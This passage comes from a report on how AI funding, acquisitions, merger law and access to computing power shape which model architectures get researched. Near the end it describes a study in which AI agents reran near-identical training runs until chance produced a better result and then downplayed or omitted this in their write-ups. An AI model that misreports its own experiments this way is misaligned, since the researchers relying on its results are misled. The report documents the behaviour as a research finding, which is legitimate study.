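Governments and charities can fund a design because it is safer, even if no one could sell it, but their budgets are tiny compared with those of AI companies.

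The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It aims to develop AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on systems with mathematical guarantees. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. In the United States, the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on learning systems with safety guarantees, part of it from the charity Open Philanthropy.

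Together these total roughly $155 million over several years. Ineffable's first round was about seven times as large, and Safe Superintelligence's latest round was about thirty times as large. The National Science Foundation's yearly budget, which covers fields from astronomy to zoology, is about $9 billion. That is not much more than Safe Superintelligence has raised since 2024.

The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage for some kinds of work, such as research on proofs, where salaries are the main cost. At £150,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, ARIA's £59 million would support about a hundred people for four years, which is a large group for such a specialised subject. The money runs out quickly when researchers need to train a large model to test whether a design still works at scale. Public computing programmes can cover part of that cost.

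ARIA also changed course on its Safeguarded AI programme. In late 2025 it dropped a plan to give £18 million to a new organisation that would develop the programme's machine-learning side, and broadened its work on mathematical tools. It reasoned that general-purpose frontier models were improving fast enough to do much of that development. This is some evidence for the rival explanation that the field converged on the dominant models because they worked. ARIA has no product to protect and no investors to repay, and it chose its programme for safety, yet it too moved towards using those models for that reason. The decision may have been sensible, since a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of what wrote it, but it leaves the programme more dependent on the companies whose designs it was meant to supplement.

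The Alignment Project depends on large AI companies for money. Its backers include OpenAI, which committed £5.6 million, as well as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic. Much of its research is about controlling or understanding AI models in general, so only part of its £27 million pays for work on different architectures.

Public funding can be unstable as well as small. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Congress preserved most of the budget in January 2026, but until then researchers had good reason to choose work less risky for their careers than a five-year project on an unfashionable architecture.

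### Ideas that no investor sees

Funding records omit research that companies pay for internally. Google's own budget for unusual designs is not in venture databases, though it could easily exceed all the funding in the table. Parker-Holder worked on Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds, at Google DeepMind before co-founding Emulate. Google therefore paid for this alternative first, and the new lab's funding reflects researchers leaving Google more than the start of a new idea. LeCun and Silver also developed their approaches inside large companies. The size of a funding round does not show whether they left because those companies would not take the work far enough or because investors offered more money and freedom.

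Fame also makes this funding harder to interpret. Investors gave $1.1 billion to Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They might have given him as much for a conventional lab, and an unknown researcher with the same plan might have got nothing. The neolabs show that a few dozen celebrated scientists can raise money for unusual research, but they are poor evidence of whether other researchers can.

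The largest gap in the records is the projects that nobody proposed. Suppose a hundred researchers each have a promising idea for a safer architecture. Ninety never write a proposal because they expect investors to ask how it will overtake the leading language models. The other ten write proposals, and five of them raise money. The recorded success rate would look healthy at 50 percent, although only 5 percent of the ideas received funding. If consolidation discouraged the ninety, its main effect would be missing from the records. The records would be the same if the ninety had instead looked closely at their ideas and decided they would not work.

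Rejected applications would help a little. Venture firms rarely keep or publish them in a usable form, but public agencies such as ARIA and the National Science Foundation receive written proposals with dates, budgets and reviewers' comments. Counting the proposals for a different architecture each year could show whether researchers stopped applying before or after funders started refusing. Learning about researchers who never applied would require interviews.

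## Acquisitions and mass hirings of AI start-ups

A start-up that raises money for an unusual design can still lose control of it if a larger company buys the start-up or hires away its researchers. Economic models differ on whether the larger company would then drop, keep or expand the research. AI deals since 2014 include examples of all three.

### How takeovers avoid merger review

A company that buys a start-up outright gets its staff, its technology and the right to cancel its projects. Google bought the British lab DeepMind this way in 2014.

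Since 2024, large technology companies have often made licence-and-hire deals instead of acquiring AI start-ups. The large company hires the start-up's founders and many of its researchers, and pays for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, which the start-up can still license to others. The start-up continues to exist, but without many of the people who could develop its technology further.

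A large company can also buy a minority stake in an AI developer and tie it to a cloud contract, under which the developer spends much of the money renting the investor's computers. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers the three largest such partnerships. It puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

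In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire another's shares or assets if this may substantially lessen competition. Companies must also notify the authorities before most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to the law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). But a company that hires people acquires neither shares nor assets, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with the start-up. Minority stakes can also avoid notification. According to the legal site Mondaq, a stake in a business that isn't a corporation has to be notified only if it gives the buyer control, and OpenAI's commercial arm wasn't a corporation when Microsoft invested.

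The authorities can still challenge a deal that nobody reported to them, though they may learn of it only after the researchers have moved. In a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department, the US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) pointed to a rule that lets the agencies ignore a deal's form if the companies chose it to avoid notification. That intent is difficult to prove. Nvidia made such a deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Nvidia's likely defence, which is that the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists, and its engineers were free to change jobs. These points could all be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

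The penalty is also small. Failing to notify costs about $53,000 a day, or about $19 million a year. That is roughly 0.1 percent of the $17 billion at which Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) values the deal. (The senators give $20 billion.)

### What became of the research

When Google bought DeepMind, the lab specialised in reinforcement learning with neural networks. Its best-known system had learned to play Atari games using only the screen pixels and the score. Google's own AI group, Google Brain, worked mostly on recognising images and speech, so the purchase brought in a different line of research.

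Google reportedly paid over $500 million for DeepMind and then spent much more on it. The lab's 2019 accounts show a loss of £477 million, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. The research led to AlphaGo and to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is the clearest case of a buyer's money expanding an unusual research programme. Few investors would have paid so much for so long without a product to sell.

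Google kept Brain and DeepMind separate for nine years. Brain invented the transformer, but Korinek and Vipra write that the rapid rise of language models surprised both groups. Google merged them in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the combined group's main product is Gemini, a family of language models. Merger authorities had nothing to review because Google already owned both groups. If the merger narrowed Google's research, the timing suggests that the cause was pressure from a competitor rather than Google's purchase of DeepMind nine years earlier. DeepMind's other work continued, including AlphaProof, which combines reinforcement learning with computer-checked mathematics.

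Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 had much less effect on what anyone was researching. Inflection built large language models and a chatbot called Pi, meant as a sympathetic companion. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) attributes Pi's emotional skill to fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples after the main training. Pi therefore differed from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, more in manner than in architecture.

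Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team in a deal that reportedly cost about $650 million. Microsoft told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that it didn't want a second chatbot or the users of Pi, Inflection's chatbot. The team continued its plans for consumer products inside Microsoft, while Inflection turned to business customers and announced a limit on how many messages people could exchange with Pi.

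Adept trained models to operate ordinary software by, for example, clicking through menus and filling in forms. It introduced its first model, ACT-1, as a "Transformer for Actions", so Adept's work, too, differed in its task rather than its architecture. In June 2024 Amazon hired two thirds of the staff and licensed the technology, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. LatestLY reported that Adept's former chief executive, David Luan, later wrote that Amazon's lab had successfully scaled up training techniques first developed at Adept. Luan has an interest in saying so, but Amazon did release a product that operates software, Nova Act. Luan left in February 2026, by which time four of the five co-founders who had joined Amazon were gone, according to GeekWire. Amazon says the lab still works on such systems under another leader.

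Character.AI had trained its own language models for a popular chatbot service. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and about 30 of its roughly 130 employees to work on Gemini, and *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that the start-up then stopped developing its own models in favour of open ones such as Meta's Llama. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* puts the price of the deal at 2.7 billion US dollars. The market lost a developer but probably not an architecture, since one of the founders, Noam Shazeer, had helped to invent the transformer at Google.

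Groq differed more from its buyer, Nvidia. It designs chips for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Nvidia's chips fetch much of their data from separate memory chips, while Groq's store a model's parameters on the processor and follow a schedule that software sets in advance. Groq's chips still run conventional language models, so they are an alternative to Nvidia's hardware but not to the transformer.

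Groq said the people moving to Nvidia would "help advance and scale the licensed technology". After Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs for a reported $370 million in 2015, Annapurna similarly went on to design several generations of chips for Amazon, including some for training AI models. But Amazon had no chip sales to lose, and Nvidia sells chips that Groq's design could replace. Nvidia therefore has more reason to hold that design back, although it could also profit by selling both kinds of chip.

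Some later deals involved no distinct model design. Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google, Scale's largest customer, then left because it saw the company as part of a competitor. A minority stake can damage a start-up even if the investor cancels none of its projects.

### Would the research have survived?

None of the start-ups in these deals offered an architecture designed to be easier to inspect, to limit what the system can do, or to allow proof that it stays within set limits. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but such a board doesn't change how a company's systems compute. Groq's chips run a model in a predictable amount of time, but they don't make its answers more predictable. No buyer in these deals is documented to have shelved a safer architecture.

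A company could easily buy a small AI lab and drop its project without attracting notice. An FTC study found 616 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. About 65 percent cost between $1 million and $25 million, roughly what a small lab with an untested design might sell for. More than three quarters of the 616 deals included non-compete clauses for founders and other key employees. If a buyer dropped a project, its inventors might have had to wait before reviving it elsewhere.

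In the larger deals, the research might have shrunk even without a buyer. Adept said its original plan would have required devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models, according to GeekWire. Character.AI had always struggled to earn revenue, according to Futurism, and its interim chief executive said it couldn't keep up with better-funded competitors. These explanations were convenient for companies whose deals were drawing regulators' attention, but they are plausible given how fast the cost of training a leading model was rising. The French developer Mistral, a start-up of similar age in which Microsoft took only a small stake, did stay independent and keep training its own models, but those were also transformers.

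### What the competition authorities decided

The CMA had to decide whether hiring a team could count as a merger. Under British law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be a group of employees and their know-how if the buyer can use them to carry on the business. AI products go out of date quickly without the people who develop them, so the CMA treated Inflection's team as the core of the business. It added that acquiring such a team could fall under merger control even if the buyer acquired no other assets.

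The CMA then cleared the deal in September 2024, six months after the team had moved. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British chatbot visits, and competitors could easily copy its features if customers came to value them. The CMA considered innovation mainly by asking whether Inflection's ideas put pressure on its competitors. A lab with a promising but unproven architecture and no customers would put little pressure on anyone, so its purchase could pass this test even if nobody else was working on the design.

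The law firm Macfarlanes describes three levels of control in British law: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and legal control. The CMA can review a deal that moves an investor up a level, even if the investor buys only a minority stake. In the Inflection case, it assumed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, far too long ago to review. *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records that the CMA decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation, 15 months after first asking for comments. The companies had changed important terms of the partnership in the meantime. The law firm Weil reports that the CMA also accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral.

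The FTC's staff report of January 2025 described the American partnerships without judging whether they were legal. The agreements gave the cloud companies, to varying degrees, a share of revenue, consultation rights and access to intellectual property. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and that the cloud companies could use what they learned to build competing products. That risk could discourage a developer from trying a new architecture, since a cloud company that also builds its own models might see it early. The partners also planned to design chips together around the developers' models, which could make it more expensive to switch to a very different model.

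The report also noted that the agreements left open the possibility of a full takeover by the cloud companies. No cloud company has since taken over OpenAI or Anthropic, though both depend on their cloud partners. Anthropic may have avoided a takeover partly because its two main backers, Amazon and Google, compete with each other.

FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson partly dissented from the staff report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). A year later, as chairman, he announced that the agency was beginning to examine licence-and-hire deals. No authority had reversed one by then, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the agency's top antitrust official said in March 2026 that such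 deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting rules. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough.

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq became public in September 2026. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Undoing it would be hard in any case, because a court can't order researchers to return to their old employer.

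### Dow, DuPont and lost research

The European Commission has gone further than the CMA did in the Inflection case, though in a different industry. Dow and DuPont, two American chemical companies, announced a merger in 2015. Both developed pesticides, and the Commission counted only five companies worldwide that did research across the whole field. In 2017 it approved the merger on condition that DuPont sell a large part of its pesticide business, including nearly all of its pesticide research organisation.

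Merger authorities usually look for lost competition between products that are on sale or close to it. In the Dow-DuPont merger, the European Commission also treated reduced research effort as a harm, even though nobody could yet name the products that would be lost. It reasoned that a new Dow pesticide would take some sales from DuPont's products, an effect called cannibalization, so the merged company would gain less from developing it than an independent Dow would.

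Dow and DuPont argued that a merger could also encourage research. The Commission replied that intellectual property rights already let inventors capture the value of their inventions, whether or not they have competitors. Das and colleagues disagree. They argue that similar products reduce an invention's value even if competitors respect its patent, and that a merged company can prevent that loss.

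The Commission's approach could protect an AI architecture that has no customers yet. It would be most useful if two of the few companies able to train leading models wanted to merge, since that case most resembles the pesticide industry. It would be harder to apply to the purchase of a 30-person lab, because the authority would have to show that the lab's research mattered to the whole field. Selling the research organisation as a unit would do little good if the researchers had already left.

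### Founders who expect a buyout

The prospect of an acquisition can also influence research. In an example with invented numbers, a founder can spend $40 million on one of two projects. An add-on for existing language models has a 50 percent chance of working, and a new architecture has a 10 percent chance.

| Project | Value if it works and stays independent | Expected value | Price a buyer would pay if it works | Expected price |
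|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on | $60m | $30m | $200m | $100m |
| New architecture | $300m | $30m | $600m | $60m |

The prospect of a buyout makes both projects worth their cost when neither was before, so the new architecture can now be funded. But the add-on has an expected profit of $60 million, against $20 million for the architecture. A founder who can do only one will choose the add-on, while investors with enough money and enough founders will fund both. If buyers paid less for designs that threatened their own products, the architecture might no longer be worth funding. At a buyout price of $350 million, for example, its expected price would be $35 million, which doesn't cover its cost.

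A 2024 model by Igor Letina, Armin Schmutzler and Regina Seibel supports caution about banning acquisitions. In the model, a ban either reduces innovation or leaves it unchanged, because start-ups lose the reward of being bought. Licence-and-hire deals can also provide this reward. Character.AI's investors received about two and a half times the previous funding round's share price, even though the company gave up developing its own models.

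Buyers may also want a team mainly to keep it away from a competitor. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) calls this talent hoarding and argues that start-ups are especially exposed to it, because running one clearly shows the ability of people who may not yet be widely known. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has described the practice as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". A founder who expects this kind of purchase has less reason to care whether the buyer would use the start-up's design, since the buyer is paying for the team.

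Hoarding talent works only while people stay, however, and most of Adept's founders left Amazon in less than two years. Luan wrote on leaving that AI was so close to human-level ability that it was time to focus on teaching it brand new capabilities. A founder in that position has money and a reputation with investors, so they can take a bigger risk the second time.

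## Access to computing power and which architectures are tested at scale

A founder with money and a new design still needs access to computing power to train it. Investors and other researchers rarely trust an architecture just because it works in a small model, and the tests that would persuade them need many specialised chips. If a few companies control most of those chips, they may decide which designs are tested at scale without buying or blocking any other company.

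### Why one size is not enough

A design that works well in a small model can have weaknesses in a large one. In early 2025 the Chinese developer MiniMax released a model that mostly used linear attention. Like a state-space model, linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size. The design had matched ordinary attention on the standard tests, but at larger scale MiniMax's engineers found clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. The company went back to ordinary attention for its next main model, M2.

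A scaling comparison is meant to catch such problems early. Researchers train each design at several sizes and on several amounts of text, measure the loss (how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen), and fit a curve to the results. The usual curve is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The second term is the loss due to the model being too small, and the third is the loss due to too little text. The exponents α and β set how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

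*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, run mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The researchers tested three designs: an ordinary transformer, a network built only from Gated DeltaNet layers (a modern relative of linear attention), and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. They trained each design on the same data at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each model after five amounts of text.

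When Merrill and colleagues let all five constants vary, the margins of error were too wide to separate the designs. They then fixed both exponents at 0.22 and found one clear difference, in B, which was 12 percent lower for the hybrid (83.7) than for the transformer (94.9). To bring the third term down to the same level, the hybrid therefore needs 43 percent fewer tokens than the transformer, since (83.7 / 94.9)^(1/0.22) = 0.57.

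The network with no attention layers shows why model size matters when comparing architectures. At 1 billion parameters, it needed about 22 percent more text than the transformer to reach the same loss, so a laboratory that stopped testing at that size would probably have dropped it. The fitted curves predict that at 70 billion parameters it would need about 40 percent less text than the transformer. Nobody has checked that prediction, which is for a model 70 times larger than the largest one in the fit.

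Even the hybrid's lead is uncertain at larger budgets. For a training run of 10^22 operations, the curves predict a loss 0.04 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. When Merrill and colleagues checked their transformer curve against a real model with 32 billion parameters, the curve was off by 0.03, nearly as much as the predicted lead. A full training run gives stronger evidence. Their hybrid with 7 billion parameters reached the same loss as Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, with 35 percent fewer tokens.

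These comparisons measure how efficiently a design learns to predict text, so a network could be easier to inspect at every size and still score worse. Researchers would have to test inspectability separately, but they could do so on the same trained models without paying for more training.

### What it costs to test one alternative

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, measured how long well-known models take to train on hardware that a university might own. We can use these times to estimate the cost of a small scaling comparison. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI), cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

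The table assumes that a researcher trains both the new design and a transformer, with ten attempts at the smallest size to find good settings, three at the middle size and one at the largest.

| Parameters | Days on eight H100s | Cost of one run | Runs per design | Cost for both designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 3 | $1,600 | 10 | $31,600 |
| 2.8 billion | 15 | $7,900 | 3 | $47,300 |
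| 6.9 billion | 32 | $16,800 | 1 | $33,700 |

The total is about $113,000, for 41,000 hours of GPU time. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it would be $145,000.

The training times in the table are for transformers, and an unusual design may well train more slowly. Khandelwal and colleagues also timed Mamba, a state-space model. The version with 2.8 billion parameters took 37 days to train on eight H100s, compared with 15 days for the transformer of the same size. The researchers kept each model's original training recipe, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap. If the same ratio held at every size, the cost would rise to about $195,000.

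The transformers in the table also date from 2023 and were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Merrill and colleagues used up to 6 trillion. On 6 trillion tokens, one run at the largest size would cost about $340,000, and one run of each design would cost about $670,000 in total.

Testing an architecture at the size of a leading model costs far more. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, also from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. An H100 running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 14 million hours to do this, which would cost $38 million. A neolab with $1 billion could pay for several such runs, although each would still be far smaller than the training runs for today's leading models.

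### Who has the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own most of the world's AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computers that they rent abroad.

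Owners don't use all of these chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, which also compete with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. In H100 equivalents, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five estimates add up to 6.1 million, about 30 percent of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million.

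Much of the remaining computing power is used to pick advertisements, recommend videos or serve other cloud customers. A start-up with money can therefore usually rent chips, even from a competitor. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The gap in experimental capacity is far larger than the gap in access. OpenAI devoted about half of its computing power to research and training in 2025. At December's level, that half could have run the whole $113,000 comparison in under three minutes. Cost can't be what stops a leading company from testing an alternative at these sizes, though its senior researchers' limited time might be. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The leading companies may well have already tried many of the neglected designs without publishing the results.

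### Universities and public computers

In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from universities. The 2021 and 2024 figures cover different sets of models, so they don't show that industry's share declined.

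These figures describe a move from universities to companies that was nearly complete by 2021, before the current boom in language models. Because a hundred small firms could have produced the same 96 percent, the figures do not show concentration among companies, although they are often quoted as evidence of it.

Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers in April 2024 what hardware they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting from cloud companies. Only 17 percent trained models from scratch, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The survey was small, recruited through social media and word of mouth, and is now more than two years old. Some respondents will have better chips today, though the leading companies' supply has grown much faster. (OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025 alone.)

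The smallest model in the cost table takes 12 days to train on four Nvidia A100s, older chips common in universities. The middle one takes 71 days and the largest 170. Most of these researchers could therefore have managed one or two runs at the smallest size, where results are least reliable.

Limited access to computing power affects science as well as products. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that links pictures to text. Researchers first credited its success to its training goal. Three years later, more careful experiments showed that the goal mattered less than they had thought, but by then the field had built on the first explanation. University groups are well placed to run such checks, and might have done so sooner with more hardware.

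Computing power also seems to affect which work gets noticed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that projects with more GPU power are more likely to appear at top venues. That could be because reviewers favour large experiments or because strong groups attract both chips and good ideas. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) qualifies this link for language research.

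Public programmes could fill part of the gap. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, and gives researchers time on government supercomputers as well as credits and services donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent centre to run it. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years. Existing national computers mostly serve the universities that already do the most research. Between 2014 and 2023, these accounted for about 71 percent of users and three quarters of computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

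Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. The whole machine could finish the $113,000 comparison in under eight hours. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 would take the whole machine three and a half months, and nobody else in the country could use it during that time. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues reported that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 H100s.

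Public computers are already large enough to test a neglected architecture at 7 billion parameters, well beyond what a university group can do alone, but not large enough to train a promising design at the scale of frontier models. Whether they are used for such tests depends on which researchers get computing time.

### The hardware lottery

The way chips work also gives some designs an advantage. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

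Neural networks once lost out to other approaches because ordinary processors were too slow to train large networks. GPUs, made for video games, turned out to be very good at the arithmetic that training requires. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team trained a similar one with a few GPUs.

A GPU is fast when it can do thousands of multiplications at once. Transformers suit GPUs well because they can process every token of a passage in parallel during training. Older recurrent networks process tokens in order because each step needs the result of the previous one, so a 1,000-token passage takes 1,000 sequential steps while most of the chip sits idle. Programs based on explicit logic are an even worse fit because they follow branching chains of rules and do little multiplication.

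State-space models and related designs became popular again only after researchers reworked their calculations to run in parallel on GPUs. This is encouraging for other designs that can be reworked in the same way, but it also means that the alternatives now getting attention are mostly those with much the same hardware requirements as the transformer.

More competition among chip makers might not help much. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but these are also built mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, because their customers' models need that. Each purchase makes the next one more sensible, as with petrol cars and filling stations in Arthur's model of lock-in. A logic program can still run on ordinary processors, which are cheap, but it can't benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent on making neural networks faster.

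### What released models change

The leading American companies keep their architectures secret, so open-weight models are the best evidence of what developers build when they can afford large training runs. Their architectures vary more than the word "transformer" suggests.

The most common change to the transformer is the mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters in a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The Allen Institute for AI found in 2024 that such a model could reach the performance of an ordinary one in about half the training time.

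Other developers have replaced most of the attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both use about three linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention, the same ratio that Merrill and colleagues chose. Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines state-space layers with a few attention layers. The main attraction is memory. In the comparison by Merrill and colleagues, a standard attention layer has to store about 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte however long the text is. (Olmo 3 had already saved most of this by letting three quarters of its layers look back only 4,096 tokens, which takes 16 megabytes each.)

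Developers keep some attention layers because a fixed-size summary loses details. Merrill and colleagues showed this by training small models on two kinds of task. State tracking means following a situation that changes with each step, like a ball under shuffled cups. Recall means looking up one entry in a long list. As the tasks got longer, the transformer stayed nearly perfect at recall but failed at state tracking, and the network without attention did the reverse. A hybrid of the two handled both tasks, as well as a combined task on which the other models got worse.

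Text diffusion, in which a model revises a whole passage at once, is the larger departure. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model released by Chinese researchers in 2025, did about as well on many tests as a conventional model of that size. But in an earlier controlled comparison, members of the same group found that diffusion needed about 16 times as much computing power as a conventional model to reach the same loss. A company would need a strong reason to use that much more computing power, and diffusion's supporters usually cite faster writing.

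Controlled comparisons at a useful size are rare, and even the good ones leave doubt about how much the architecture contributed. After all its training, the hybrid built by Merrill and colleagues beat Olmo 3 in every broad subject area they tested. Before the stage that adapts it to long texts, it scored 43.1 on the exam-style test MMLU Pro, against 36.6 for Olmo 3. But they had also changed the later training, doubling the batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment) and merging two separate runs, so architecture may not account for the whole gain. On a test with very long texts, the hybrid's lead shrinks from 14 points to 6 when both models use the same method of adapting to such texts. The first stage of training provides better evidence because the two recipes were closest there. In that stage, the hybrid needed less text and computing power, and it scored higher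 than Olmo 3 in maths but lower in coding.

Developers almost always made these changes to cut costs or improve capabilities. Merrill and colleagues argue for hybrids because hybrids learn from less text and can represent more kinds of computation. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba emphasised cheaper training or faster answers. None of the designs was introduced to make a model easier to inspect or to keep its actions within proven limits. Some may make inspection slightly harder because they keep a running summary that blends everything the model has read, while attention leaves a record of which earlier tokens each step drew on. Better state tracking could also let a model do more of its reasoning in hidden states instead of written words.

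Chinese companies, which have about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, released many of these designs. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, so they have a strong reason to look for architectures that need fewer. Unequal access can therefore widen the search for designs as well as narrow it, but the extra searching is for more efficient designs.

### Falling prices and AI-run experiments

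Access might widen by itself if AI keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one maths test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

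Much of the fall in the price of using an already trained model comes from companies training smaller models to do what larger ones did before. Someone with a new architecture has to train it from the beginning, and for that the price of chips matters more. That price has recently gone up. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent on October 1.

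Better software and newer chips make it easier to train a model of a given size. Pythia-1B originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues timed the model and found settings that would need little more than a third of that GPU time. But the model size needed for a convincing comparison keeps growing, so a comparison at 7 billion parameters will persuade fewer people next year, even though it will cost less. The computing power used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, which is about a fivefold increase each year.

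AI agents could also reduce the other large cost, skilled labour. An agent can write the training code for an unusual design, start the runs and tabulate the results overnight for a small research group. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested how well agents do when they also have to supply the idea. They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each (about $8,000 at the price above) and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

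GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models with prior exposure to the human method did better but did not match it. The test covers a single problem. It also concerns training methods rather than architectures, so it is only indirect evidence about the search for new designs.

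The agents' conduct matters as much to that search as their scores. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, then played this down in their write-ups or left it out. Comparisons of architectures are especially easy to distort this way because the differences are so small. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid and its transformer counterpart ended the first stage of training with losses of 2.14 and 2.17. An agent that ran one design ten times and the other once could easily report a false winner.

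AI agents are more useful when a person supplies the idea and someone can check the outcome. Based on two case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Loss is easy to verify if a person fixes the number of runs in advance. It is much harder to measure whether a network has become easier to understand, so cheap agents will probably speed up the search for efficient architectures before the search for safer ones.

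## Measured effects of mergers and break-ups in other industries

Entering the AI market became more expensive in the same years that transformers were succeeding, so the market's history can't show how consolidation affects research. Other industries offer better comparisons. Drug companies have merged hundreds of times and keep unusually good records of their projects, and governments have forced a few dominant firms to share their patents or split up.

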